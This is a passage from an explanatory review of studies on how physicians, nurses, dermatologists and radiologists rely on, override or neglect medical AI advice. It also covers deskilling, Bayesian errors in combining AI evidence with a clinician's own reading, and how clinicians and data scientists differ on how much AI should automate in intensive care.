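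The same calculation doesn't justify the physicians' ratings of the useless drug. In the second experiment, the results that the average physician saw were compatible with an effectiveness of at most about 40 in one group and 34 in the other, but their average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2. The physicians' clearest mistake was therefore believing that the drug worked, and they might well have made it without any AI. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the same labels from another source, or no labels. They show that physicians can stick with an AI's wrong classification, but they don't show that physicians would abandon a colleague's more readily.

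Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been sensible. Physicians learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and nothing these participants knew about the disease gave them one. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the AI. But the researchers argue that the physicians should at least have based their ratings on the recoveries they had seen.

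Physicians who thought more highly of AI were not detectably more influenced by the labels, though the researchers had expected them to be. The first experiment measured both physicians' general attitudes to AI and how reliable they found this particular AI. Here too, stated trust did not predict reliance, although physicians rated the AI's reliability only after the task and no other experiment included these measures.

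### Laypeople on the same task

In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave almost the same task to 99 internet users and 170 psychology students. The drug was effective in the internet users' version and useless in the students' version. Some participants had a tight budget for buying doses, and others had plenty of money.

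Laypeople also believed the wrong labels. In both experiments and with both budgets, they rated the drug as more effective for patients with the more favourable label. Internet users with the larger budget gave the drug to both groups about equally often, which should have made it easier to see that the label didn't matter, but their ratings still followed the label. With either budget, students who had a useless drug gave it less often to patients labelled non-sensitive.

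Physicians appeared to do slightly worse than the internet users who had a large budget, because they treated the two groups of patients very differently. But the two versions of the task weren't the same. The laypeople weren't told that the labels came from an AI, and they were instructed to heal as many patients as possible and manage the budget efficiently. The comparison therefore shows that physicians can make the same error as laypeople, but it can't establish whether they are more or less gullible.

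This is less surprising than it sounds, because medical knowledge was little help in the task. Physicians know what a melanoma looks like, but they have never seen a patient with Lyndsay syndrome. The habit of comparing treated patients with untreated ones would have helped, and statisticians and data scientists have that habit, while busy general practitioners may not. Vinas and colleagues suspect that physicians with research training would do better, though they didn't compare them with other physicians.

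### Nurses and a misleading prediction

In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, participants had to piece together the evidence against the AI across 60 patients. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) put the relevant evidence for each patient on one screen. Their participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, monitored patients remotely and judged who was about to need emergency care.

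In the study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant assessed ten real past cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who later had an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't. They always saw a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's prediction as a percentage, the AI's annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's state, both, or neither.

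The AI's predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60% when they were most accurate and worsened it by more than 100% when they were most wrong. An accuracy score can't fall by more than 100%, but a measure of error can rise by more than that. For example, a nurse whose rating is two points from the ideal without AI and more than four points from it with AI has more than doubled her error. Both figures come from extreme cases, so an average over all ten patients would be less dramatic.

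Participants had enough information to notice when the AI's prediction conflicted with other evidence. A patient's vital signs could look stable next to a prediction of an emergency, and sometimes the annotations didn't support the prediction beside them. The annotations still made very little difference to participants' ratings. The AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says its presence "swept everything else away". The ratings alone can't show whether participants didn't look closely at the rest of the screen once they had seen the bar, or looked and trusted the bar more.

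Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to support many conclusions about licensed nurses in general. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but it couldn't show how experienced nurses would respond because the sample included hardly any. Ratings of concern are also only an indirect measure of decisions, since a nurse who feels less worried than she should might still check on the patient an hour later.

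Morey and colleagues recommend that hospitals test how people and an AI perform together, including in cases where the AI does badly as well as cases where it does well. Going by their results, if a hospital tried out this software on ten patients for whom its predictions were good, it would find only an improvement and would learn nothing about what its nurses do when the predictions are bad.

### What a review of 45 studies found

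In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Researchers had studied expertise more often than any other factor, usually by comparing specialists with trainees or more experienced people with less experienced ones. For each outcome, the table shows how many studies found that experts scored lower than non-experts, about the same, or higher.

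| Outcome | Experts lower | No clear difference | Experts higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Trust in the AI or belief that it helps | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Following the AI's recommendations | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Experts fairly consistently have a lower opinion of the AI than non-experts do, but they follow it less in only half of the studies that measured this. Similarly, radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave lower ratings to advice they thought came from an AI, but used it much like any other advice. The most common finding was that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally. Where experts improved less, one likely reason is that they had fewer mistakes to correct.

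These counts don't directly show whether experts catch wrong advice, because an expert who follows the AI less often may be rejecting its correct answers as well as its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies reporting that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. A separate study found that clinicians with more confidence in themselves were also less likely to follow it. Participants in general trusted wrong advice less than correct advice and agreed with it less often, but wrong advice still often lowered their performance.

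A count of studies gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and a study that found "no clear difference" may have had too few experts to detect one. The studies also defined "expert" differently. Twelve of the 45 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Only two took place in real clinical settings, so the clinicians in nearly all the studies knew that their mistakes would not harm a patient.

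### Why some clinicians resist and others don't

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison explains why some clinicians catch errors and others miss them. None varied familiarity, evidence, feedback and time pressure separately while keeping the clinicians and the task the same, so the explanations that follow are mostly inference.

Familiarity with the task is the best-supported explanation. Intensive-care doctors make decisions about very sick patients every day and can tell at once that a treatment is dangerous, while nobody could have known what to expect with Lyndsay syndrome. The X-ray experiment supports this more directly, because radiologists and other physicians saw the same images and the radiologists caught more errors. But familiarity often isn't enough. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study, 50 general practitioners,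 who see skin complaints regularly, diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing what they thought was an AI's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, their share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while their confidence rose by 5.7.

To catch a wrong answer from an AI, a clinician also needs evidence that clearly contradicts it. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026) describes physicians who used written scan reports to classify fatty deposits in the arteries of the neck. Help from a language model cut the junior physicians' most common error from 88 readings to 21. However, 33 of their 800 readings were right without the AI and wrong with it. Most of these involved borderline types of deposit, where the report was ambiguous or the signs overlapped. A few may be due to chance, since a physician who reads an ambiguous report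 twice may classify it differently each time. In these borderline cases, a physician who suspects that the AI is wrong finds nothing in the report to prove it.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the nursing experiment, where the misleading prediction swayed participants even though they had independent evidence on the screen. Evidence probably protects a clinician only if she looks at it before making up her mind, or if it is striking enough to change her mind afterwards. An obvious shingles rash would be striking enough, but a slow drift in blood pressure among a dozen other readings might not be.

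The evidence that feedback helps clinicians catch wrong advice is disappointing, even though learning that the AI was wrong yesterday gives them reason to check it today. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the AI had been right and gave or took away ten points accordingly. Participants' trust fell only slightly over the 21 cases, and in one of the two sets of cases it did not clearly fall at all. They made the right choice about 66% of the time, compared with 52% for someone who rejected every recommendation.

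So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they put too much trust in an AI that was wrong more often than right. This kind of feedback teaches a clinician how often the AI fails, which helps her decide how much to trust it in general. To learn to recognise which cases it gets wrong, she would also need to see a pattern in the errors, and 21 unrelated cases may not contain one. The feedback in Vinas and colleagues' task was even harder to use because it told physicians whether a patient had recovered, but not whether the AI had been right. They had to work that out by comparing four recovery rates from memory.

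Real clinical feedback is usually worse than either. If the family doctor accepts the software's assessment and leaves the melanoma alone, he may not learn of the mistake for a year, and by then he may have forgotten what it advised. If the woman moves away, he will never find out. Clinicians who use an AI for years will therefore learn quickly about errors that show up the same day, such as a drug dose that makes a patient's blood pressure collapse, but slowly or not at all about missed disease.

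Time pressure is a plausible cause of overreliance, but these experiments hardly test it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people rely too much on automation particularly when hurried or overworked. It notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, yet AI may do this only if clinicians check less. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites earlier reviews that attribute overreliance to complex tasks, mental load and the effort of verifying an answer. Each would make a clinician less likely to look for evidence. Choudhury and colleagues limited clinicians to 45 seconds per case in half of their study and set no limit in the other half, but the two halves also used different cases, so the researchers rightly didn't attribute any difference to the time limit.

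Studies probably disagree partly because researchers measure resistance in different ways. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021) compared physicians who had an AI's list of possible diagnoses with physicians who had none. When the list left out the right diagnosis, physicians with the list were right in 27 of 88 cases and those without it in 34 of 88. A reader could take the lack of a statistically significant difference as evidence that physicians resist bad advice, or the seven fewer correct cases as evidence that they don't. The trial was too small to show which reading is right. As in the skin experiments, the comparison is also limited because most physicians got these cases wrong even without the AI.

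### Whether the skill survives regular use

All of these experiments test clinicians who learned their work with little or no AI. Their ability to catch its mistakes depends on expectations they built up by examining patients and making their own decisions. If they stop doing this because the AI does it for them, they may lose some of that ability through lack of use, which researchers call deskilling.

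The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were all very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

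A drop of six percentage points matters because doctors can't remove adenomas they don't find. One explanation is that the doctors had begun to wait for the software to mark the screen, and searched less carefully when it wasn't running. That would prevent them from checking the software's advice, since a doctor who isn't searching forms no expectation of her own to compare with it.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed between the periods could be responsible. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, and tired doctors miss more. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas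 in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first. If only their unaided skill had changed, one would expect their rate with AI to at least match that earlier rate. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times. If the doctors' habits changed instead, the change could reverse as quickly as it appeared.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes an experiment in which some volunteers had AI advice and others had none, and then everyone was tested without it. The volunteers had just learned to classify simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. The AI classified 50 of 60 samples correctly but was always wrong about one particular mixture, even though anyone could see which kind of cell was more common. People who had worked with the AI learned its mistake and tended to keep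 making it after the AI was taken away. However, they were beginners at an artificial task, and an experienced pathologist can compare the AI's advice with thousands of earlier samples.

Trainees may have more to lose than their teachers. A specialist's skill can fade after a year of using AI, but she can practise it again, whereas a medical student who has always seen the AI's answer may never acquire the skill. Crowston, who studies how software developers learn to code with generative AI, told Scientific American that people can perform well by relying on the AI's skill without developing their own. Medicine differs from software, but the concern applies to anyone who learns a craft by doing it.

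AI could also improve training. A student who diagnoses a hundred photographs of moles and sees an accurate answer after each one gets far more feedback than she would by waiting for laboratory results in a clinic. But to learn from it she has to make the diagnoses herself, and her scores while using the AI don't measure how much she has learned. A medical school would have to test her without the AI on new cases, including some that the AI gets wrong.

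## Why clinicians leave correct AI advice unused

Clinicians who keep their own answers protect patients from the AI's mistakes, but they also harm patients when the AI is right. In two large experiments, specialists received advice from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and gained almost nothing from it. Dermatologists mostly kept their first answers. Radiologists moved towards the AI's answers but combined them badly with their own observations, and trusting the AI more might not fix that.

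### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper and colleagues recruited 223 dermatologists in 2023, mostly through a single email to members of a German professional association. They had an average of 15.5 years of experience. Each judged 24 photographs of skin lesions, first alone and then with the answer of a simulated AI. The researchers told them at the start that the AI was right about 80% of the time, but didn't reveal which answers were right until the end.

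The dermatologists corrected only 139 of the 1,384 mistakes where the AI gave the right answer, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10.04%. They kept 487 of the 569 right answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%. The table compares their decisions with two simple alternatives.

| Strategy | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
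| Ignoring the AI | 0 | 0 | 63.9% |
| What the dermatologists did | 139 | 82 | 64.9% |
| Following the AI every time | 1,384 | 569 | 79.2% |

(The accuracy in the middle row also counts the nine answers that changed after the AI had agreed.)

The counts support the last row. The researchers always placed the AI's answer well inside either the range they scored as right or the range they scored as wrong, so anyone who copied it would have scored exactly as well as the AI. If the dermatologists had followed it every time, they would have lost about seven times as many right answers as they did, but still scored 14 points higher. The scoring weights a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, so these figures don't show that patients would have been better off.

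The dermatologists' average weight of advice was about 0.1 for both right and wrong advice. Küper and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists could tell the two apart to some extent, because they moved slightly further towards right advice, but the counts don't support this. Dermatologists gave up 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected only 10.0% of their mistakes after right advice. The cut-off of 60 out of 100 for malignant lesions partly explains this difference. A dermatologist who moved from 70 to 55 after wrong advice lost a right answer, but a move of the same size after right advice, from 30 to 45, did not reach the cut-off.

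### Experience without better answers

Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. Those who tended to trust technology in general also followed it more, apparently because they trusted this AI more. The paper reports that trust explained up to 24% of the differences in reliance, but its test statistics imply about 6%; it seems to have reported the correlation (0.24) without squaring it. Trust therefore did predict reliance, but weakly. The dermatologists also rated their trust after using the AI, so their behaviour may have influenced their ratings.

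Interest in technology, a feeling of being in control of it, and enjoyment of hard thinking were three other traits that had no detectable effect. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed it less, even though years of experience did not predict accuracy on these photographs. Without help, dermatologists with up to five years' experience were right 63.5% of the time, and those with more experience were right 64.1% of the time.

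The dermatologists may have overestimated their own accuracy. This is only a guess, because Küper and colleagues didn't ask them how accurate they thought they were. If a dermatologist believes that she is right 90% of the time and that her errors are independent of the AI's, she should expect an AI that is right 80% of the time to be right in only 31% of the cases where they disagree, so she keeps her answer. If she knew that she was right 64% of the time, the same calculation would give 69%, and she should usually switch. In the experiment, when only the dermatologist or only the AI was right, it was the AI 71% of the time. Overestimating their accuracy would be understandable, because in a clinic dermatologists can examine the patient and ask how long the lesion has been there.

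The experiment may also have made the AI look worse than it was. The researchers chose its errors at random, without regard to difficulty, so it may sometimes have been wrong about a lesion that any dermatologist would recognise. Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion suggests that people could have dismissed the AI after one such error. The dermatologists also received no explanation of the advice, were not paid and had no patient at risk, so they had little reason to reconsider an answer they had just given.

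### Radiologists with an AI and a patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper revised in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked from the X-ray alone, or from the X-ray plus an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a model from 2019 that used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each disease.

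Some radiologists assessed different patients in each condition. Others assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimate for a patient changed. In one version, these radiologists waited at least two weeks before assessing the same patient again, to give them time to forget the AI's prediction.

Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the combined verdict of five experienced chest specialists. If the specialists judged a disease absent and a radiologist put its probability at 30%, the radiologist's error was 0.3. The table gives the average error for the two broad findings in the main analysis, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

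| What the radiologist saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 |
| X-ray, AI and history | 0.221 |

Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%. Seeing the AI's estimate made no significant difference, although the AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Statistically combining a radiologist's own estimate with the AI's would have done better than 86% of the radiologists, so using both could have improved accuracy.

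The radiologists' estimates were about 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them, so they hadn't ignored the AI. Open distrust doesn't seem to explain the result, since only 16% described the AI as inaccurate in a survey afterwards. Lack of effort doesn't seem to either, since a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. Fear of liability for a missed disease can't fully explain it, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent.

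The average effect of zero combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted a very low probability of disease, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they were unsure themselves, and worse when they were already confident that the disease was absent. About 48% of them improved overall.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data to examine which radiologists gained most from the AI. He scored each estimate as right or wrong across 15 findings, and accuracy rose slightly, from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. This fits the idea that people leave good advice unused when they misjudge their own accuracy, but the association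 was weaker in some of his checks and doesn't show that correcting radiologists' confidence would help them.

### Two errors in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement with AI to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction as evidence independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

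Bayes' rule shows how each error changes a diagnosis. It is easiest to use with odds: if one patient in ten has a disease, the odds are 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence, by how many times more often it appears in patients who have the disease than in those who don't. The rule is then a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the reading × likelihood ratio of the AI's result, given the reading

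Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease, and the AI gives a result that is six times as common in them. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, she could multiply her prior odds of 1/9 by 4 and by 6. But if she and the AI are both responding to the same shadow, she has already counted it, and the AI's result may multiply the odds by only 2.

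| How she combines the evidence | Odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Her own reading only | 1/9 × 4 | 31% |
| Treats the AI as independent | 1/9 × 4 × 6 | 73% |
| Allows for the overlap | 1/9 × 4 × 2 | 47% |
| Treats the AI as independent but underweights it | 1/9 × 4 × √6 | 52% |

The correct answer is 47%. In the last row she both ignores the overlap and underweights the AI, shrinking its ratio of 6 to its square root, about 2.4. Her estimate is still only five points too high, because underweighting the AI partly cancels the excess weight that comes from ignoring the overlap. If her hospital persuaded her to give the AI full weight but didn't teach her about the overlap, her estimate would rise to 73%, further from the correct answer.

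The errors don't always cancel. Suppose the AI instead gives a lukewarm result that is twice as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Among patients with a shadow like this one, the same result might be only half as common in those who are ill, because the AI usually gives them a high probability. The radiologist should therefore lower her estimate from 31% to 18%. If she treats the result as independent and underweights it as before, she raises her estimate to 39%, and she would have done better without the AI.

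Radiologists in the experiment seem to have made a similar mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own would lead radiologists to update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, the AI increased their error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, where ignoring the overlap should do no harm, the AI reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where theory allows either result, it increased the error by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out, which matches the overall average.

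Underweighting the AI's advice, or automation neglect, couldn't have produced the losses alone. A clinician who moves in the right direction but not far enough ends up between her first estimate and the correct one, so if her decision changes, it changes to the one the full evidence supports. This error wastes good advice but doesn't make it harmful, as ignoring the overlap can.

### How firm the two errors are

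To estimate both errors, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' answers:

log of final odds = *b* × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + *d* × log of the radiologist's own odds

Someone who used the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would adjust the AI's likelihood ratio for the overlap. The best fit to the radiologists' behaviour had no such adjustment, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. A *b* of 0.26 turns a likelihood ratio of 6 into about 1.6, so the average radiologist discounted the AI even more heavily than the one in the example.

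The evidence for underweighting is less secure than it appears from these numbers. Radiologists may use the probability scale differently from one another, for instance by writing 30% for patients of whom only 15% have the disease. When the researchers converted each radiologist's unaided estimates into the actual frequency of disease, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgement, which is nearly equal. The model that ignores the overlap still fitted better than the alternatives. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from radiologists.

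Other radiologists have given an AI too much weight. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers that the typical radiologist found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark them. Radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI gave 14 false negatives and 14 false positives on the test's 60 mammograms, a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept.

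The tasks may explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave a probability for each disease on a list, which reminded them to consider every one. A radiologist searching a mammogram has to find any suspicious spot herself, and she may stop looking sooner if the AI marks nothing. The same radiologist could then give too little weight to the AI's assessment of a shadow she has seen and rely too heavily on the lack of a mark when she has missed one.

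### Dividing cases between the AI and the radiologist

If radiologists make these errors and training can't correct them, a hospital might do better to withhold the AI's predictions from them in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best arrangement for their data. The AI reads every X-ray first. Depending on its prediction, the case goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or to a radiologist who does. To find this arrangement, they weighed the harm of wrong decisions against the cost of radiologists' time, about $10 a patient.

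When the AI predicts with high confidence that a disease is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's judgement, but the AI alone does even better. The prediction doesn't save her time, so the hospital would pay for her time and get a worse decision than the AI would make alone. When the AI's prediction is uncertain, the radiologist is more accurate than the AI, and seeing the prediction makes her less accurate. A radiologist using the AI is therefore the best choice in few cases.

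The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how costly a missed disease is. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss were extremely costly, radiologists would handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The division that minimises harm would produce fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and save about $4.90 a patient. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI depends on radiologists' errors in combining the evidence. Without those errors, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

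*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) applied a different method to the same radiologists' data and also found that assigning cases selectively worked better than using any one arrangement for every case. When radiologists' time was treated as free, the average score rose by 0.025 on a scale where a perfect estimate scores 1. Once their time was expensive enough, the method gave every case to the AI. This supports the calculation, but it can't show that the result would hold for other radiologists or another AI.

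Hospitals mostly don't divide cases between AI and clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Agarwal and colleagues note that approved tools for clinical decisions usually support a clinician rather than act alone. Dividing the cases would let AI decide alone for some patients, which hardly any Americans accept for a diagnosis.

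### Where the division could fail

The division would leave patients worse off if radiologists knew something important that the AI didn't. The clinical history helped the radiologists, which shows that they sometimes do. The experiment probably understates how much this matters, because none of the patients had an earlier X-ray for comparison and the radiologists couldn't call the referring doctor. Similarly, a family doctor who knows that a mole has darkened since the spring has evidence that one photograph doesn't contain. A hospital could have someone check the history before it lets the AI decide alone, but that would use up part of the saving.

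Rare diseases are a more serious problem. A sample of 324 patients can show that an AI is usually right when it is confident, but it is too small to measure serious errors that happen once in a thousand cases. By a common rule of thumb, a kind of error that never appeared in the sample could still affect nearly 1% of patients. The analysis also dealt with only one finding at a time. A radiologist looking for a cloudy patch may also notice a broken rib or a tumour, but nobody will notice these if the AI closes the case without a radiologist. The hospital would need an AI that was reliable for every disease that matters, including those too rare for anyone to have tested it on properly.

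All the patients came from Stanford's health system, and a Stanford team had built the AI. At another hospital, with different machines and patients, the AI could be wrong more often at the same level of confidence. If its confidence determined which cases went to radiologists, they would see only the low-confidence cases, and no one would catch its high-confidence mistakes. Regularly giving radiologists a random sample of the cases the AI had decided would reveal the problem, though perhaps not before it had harmed some patients.

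In the experiment, radiologists read a mixture of easy and difficult cases, but if cases were divided between them and the AI, they would mainly read those the AI was uncertain about. They would soon realise this, and might expect disease more often or look harder. Agarwal and colleagues leave these reactions to future research, so their figures for radiologists working alone may not apply to radiologists who read mainly the uncertain cases.

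Even the AI's superiority depends on whose judgement is treated as correct. It did better than 78% of the radiologists when the five specialists set the standard, but better than only 43% to 48% when the standard was the average judgement of the other participating radiologists. The specialists are probably the better guide, but if the AI were only average, the case for letting it decide alone would be much weaker.

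Newer models could change the result in either direction. CheXpert dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. A more accurate model that also used the patient's notes would reduce the radiologist's advantage and justify giving more cases to the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. If the overlap is large and people ignore it, helping them with AI is never the best option, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

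A new model might detect signs that radiologists can't see. Its predictions would then overlap less with their own readings, and treating the two as independent would do less harm. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) likewise uses an AI's capability and its overlap with the person to derive whether the two should work together. Both can change with the software, so a hospital would have to measure them again whenever it changed its software. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to generative AI, which can describe what it found as well as give a probability. A radiologist who knows which shadow the AI responded to can at least check whether she has already counted it in her own reading.

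Radiologists may also reject fewer of an AI's findings as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an approved tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

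This suggests that clinicians don't leave AI advice unused forever, but it doesn't show that they learned to use it well. They would have rejected fewer of the AI's findings whether they had learned when it was right or had grown tired of disagreeing with it. Patients' mortality didn't change. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologists and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The AI may have been right about some of those patients from the start, but treatment may have dissolved the clot in others, and the later scans can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

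## Why clinicians and data scientists disagree about how much AI should do

A hospital that lets an AI decide some cases alone has to choose which ones, and it can draw on clinicians' knowledge of the patients and data scientists' knowledge of the software. A study of intensive care found that the two groups agreed about most of the work. They differed most over diagnosis, where the objections to AI came from the data scientists, although one might expect them to want more automation than clinicians do.

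### Six tasks in intensive care

For Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, the lead author's notes from 30 morning shifts helped the team to identify six core tasks of intensive-care doctors and nurses. The researchers then asked 19 data scientists how much of each task AI could take over. These were professors in fields such as bioinformatics, or employees of companies that make healthcare technology. They chose from four levels:

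- Level 1: AI can't help significantly.
- Level 2: AI helps, but a human is always needed.
- Level 3: AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
- Level 4: AI does the task alone, and humans only fix problems.

Level 2 covers the "information" and "recommendation" steps of the ladder, and level 4 is close to the "decision alone" step. Level 3 could be either "recommendation" or "decision with override", because its definition doesn't specify what happens if nobody responds to the AI.

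The researchers used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They stopped after three rounds, when more than 70% agreed on a level for every task. They also asked separately whether AI *should* be used for each task, taking ethics into account. They interviewed the clinicians, 25 physicians and 36 nurses, for 60 to 90 minutes each, so they have detailed opinions from them but no vote to compare with the data scientists' percentages.

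| Task | Data scientists' preferred level | Agreed on that level | Said AI should be used | What clinicians wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patients' data | 4 | 73% | 92% | Automation, if they needn't keep watching it |
| Writing records | 3 | 90% | 100% | Automation, with staff checking for errors |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% | Advice they could reject |
| Prescribing | 2 | 90% | 92% | Advice, but no treatment started by AI |
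| Diagnosis | 2 | 90% | 53% | Advice, with the final say theirs |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90% | 0% | No AI |

The percentages are less precise than they look. If all 19 data scientists answered the question about diagnosis, the 53% to 47% split was ten people against nine, and one person switching sides would have reversed it. The figures for the levels don't fit a group of 19. Bienefeld and colleagues describe two experts as 18.2% and one as 9.1%, which implies a group of 11, so the consensus on monitoring may have been eight people against three. A Delphi survey also encourages people to converge, although here the most popular level for each task already had 64% to 90% support in the first round.

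### The split over diagnosis

Some of the data scientists who opposed AI in diagnosis said that their field had not solved the problems of bias, transparency and fairness, and so should stay away from such consequential decisions. Others worried about the effect on doctors. One called diagnosis "the very core of medicine" and thought that giving it to AI would take away the reason people become doctors.

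None of the clinicians shared this second worry about diagnosis, and bias in AI did not come up in their answers. They all accepted AI as long as they made the final decision. They hoped it would help with rare diseases and their own biases, but they feared standardised treatment. One nurse pointed out that one patient feels fine with a blood pressure of 60 while another has already collapsed.

The two groups may have disagreed less than this suggests, because they answered different questions. The data scientists had to say yes or no to AI in diagnosis, while the clinicians could accept it on a condition. One data scientist quoted as opposing it said that AI could serve as a "recommendation engine" as long as doctors never relied on it fully, which is almost exactly what the clinicians wanted. The setting may also have affected the answers, since the data scientists wrote theirs anonymously,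 while a doctor might not admit to an interviewer that she worries about her status.

Going by the paper's labels, the same data scientist thought that prescribing would not always need human oversight and compared it to the gradual arrival of self-driving cars. So a person can want a lot of automation in one task and very little in another, and ranking whole professions on a single scale from cautious to enthusiastic is misleading.

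Later interviews in Finland also showed no simple divide. Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts in late 2024 for *Bridging perspectives*. Most AI experts said that final decisions about patients should stay with health professionals, as regulations require. Two doctors agreed, but the other two thought full automation could be acceptable in some circumstances. One AI expert said that radiologists find measuring tumours so tedious that they want it fully automated.

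The Finnish interviews included only nine people, too few to represent two professions. Five of them answered by email, and nobody was asked follow-up questions. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many held each opinion. The much larger survey of prescribers described earlier found that hardly any clinicians wanted AI to write new prescriptions on its own.

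### Knowing how models fail

Data scientists see models fail during development, often in ways that a user wouldn't notice. This could explain why they raised bias when the intensive-care clinicians did not. But the two professions differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one profession is better evidence.

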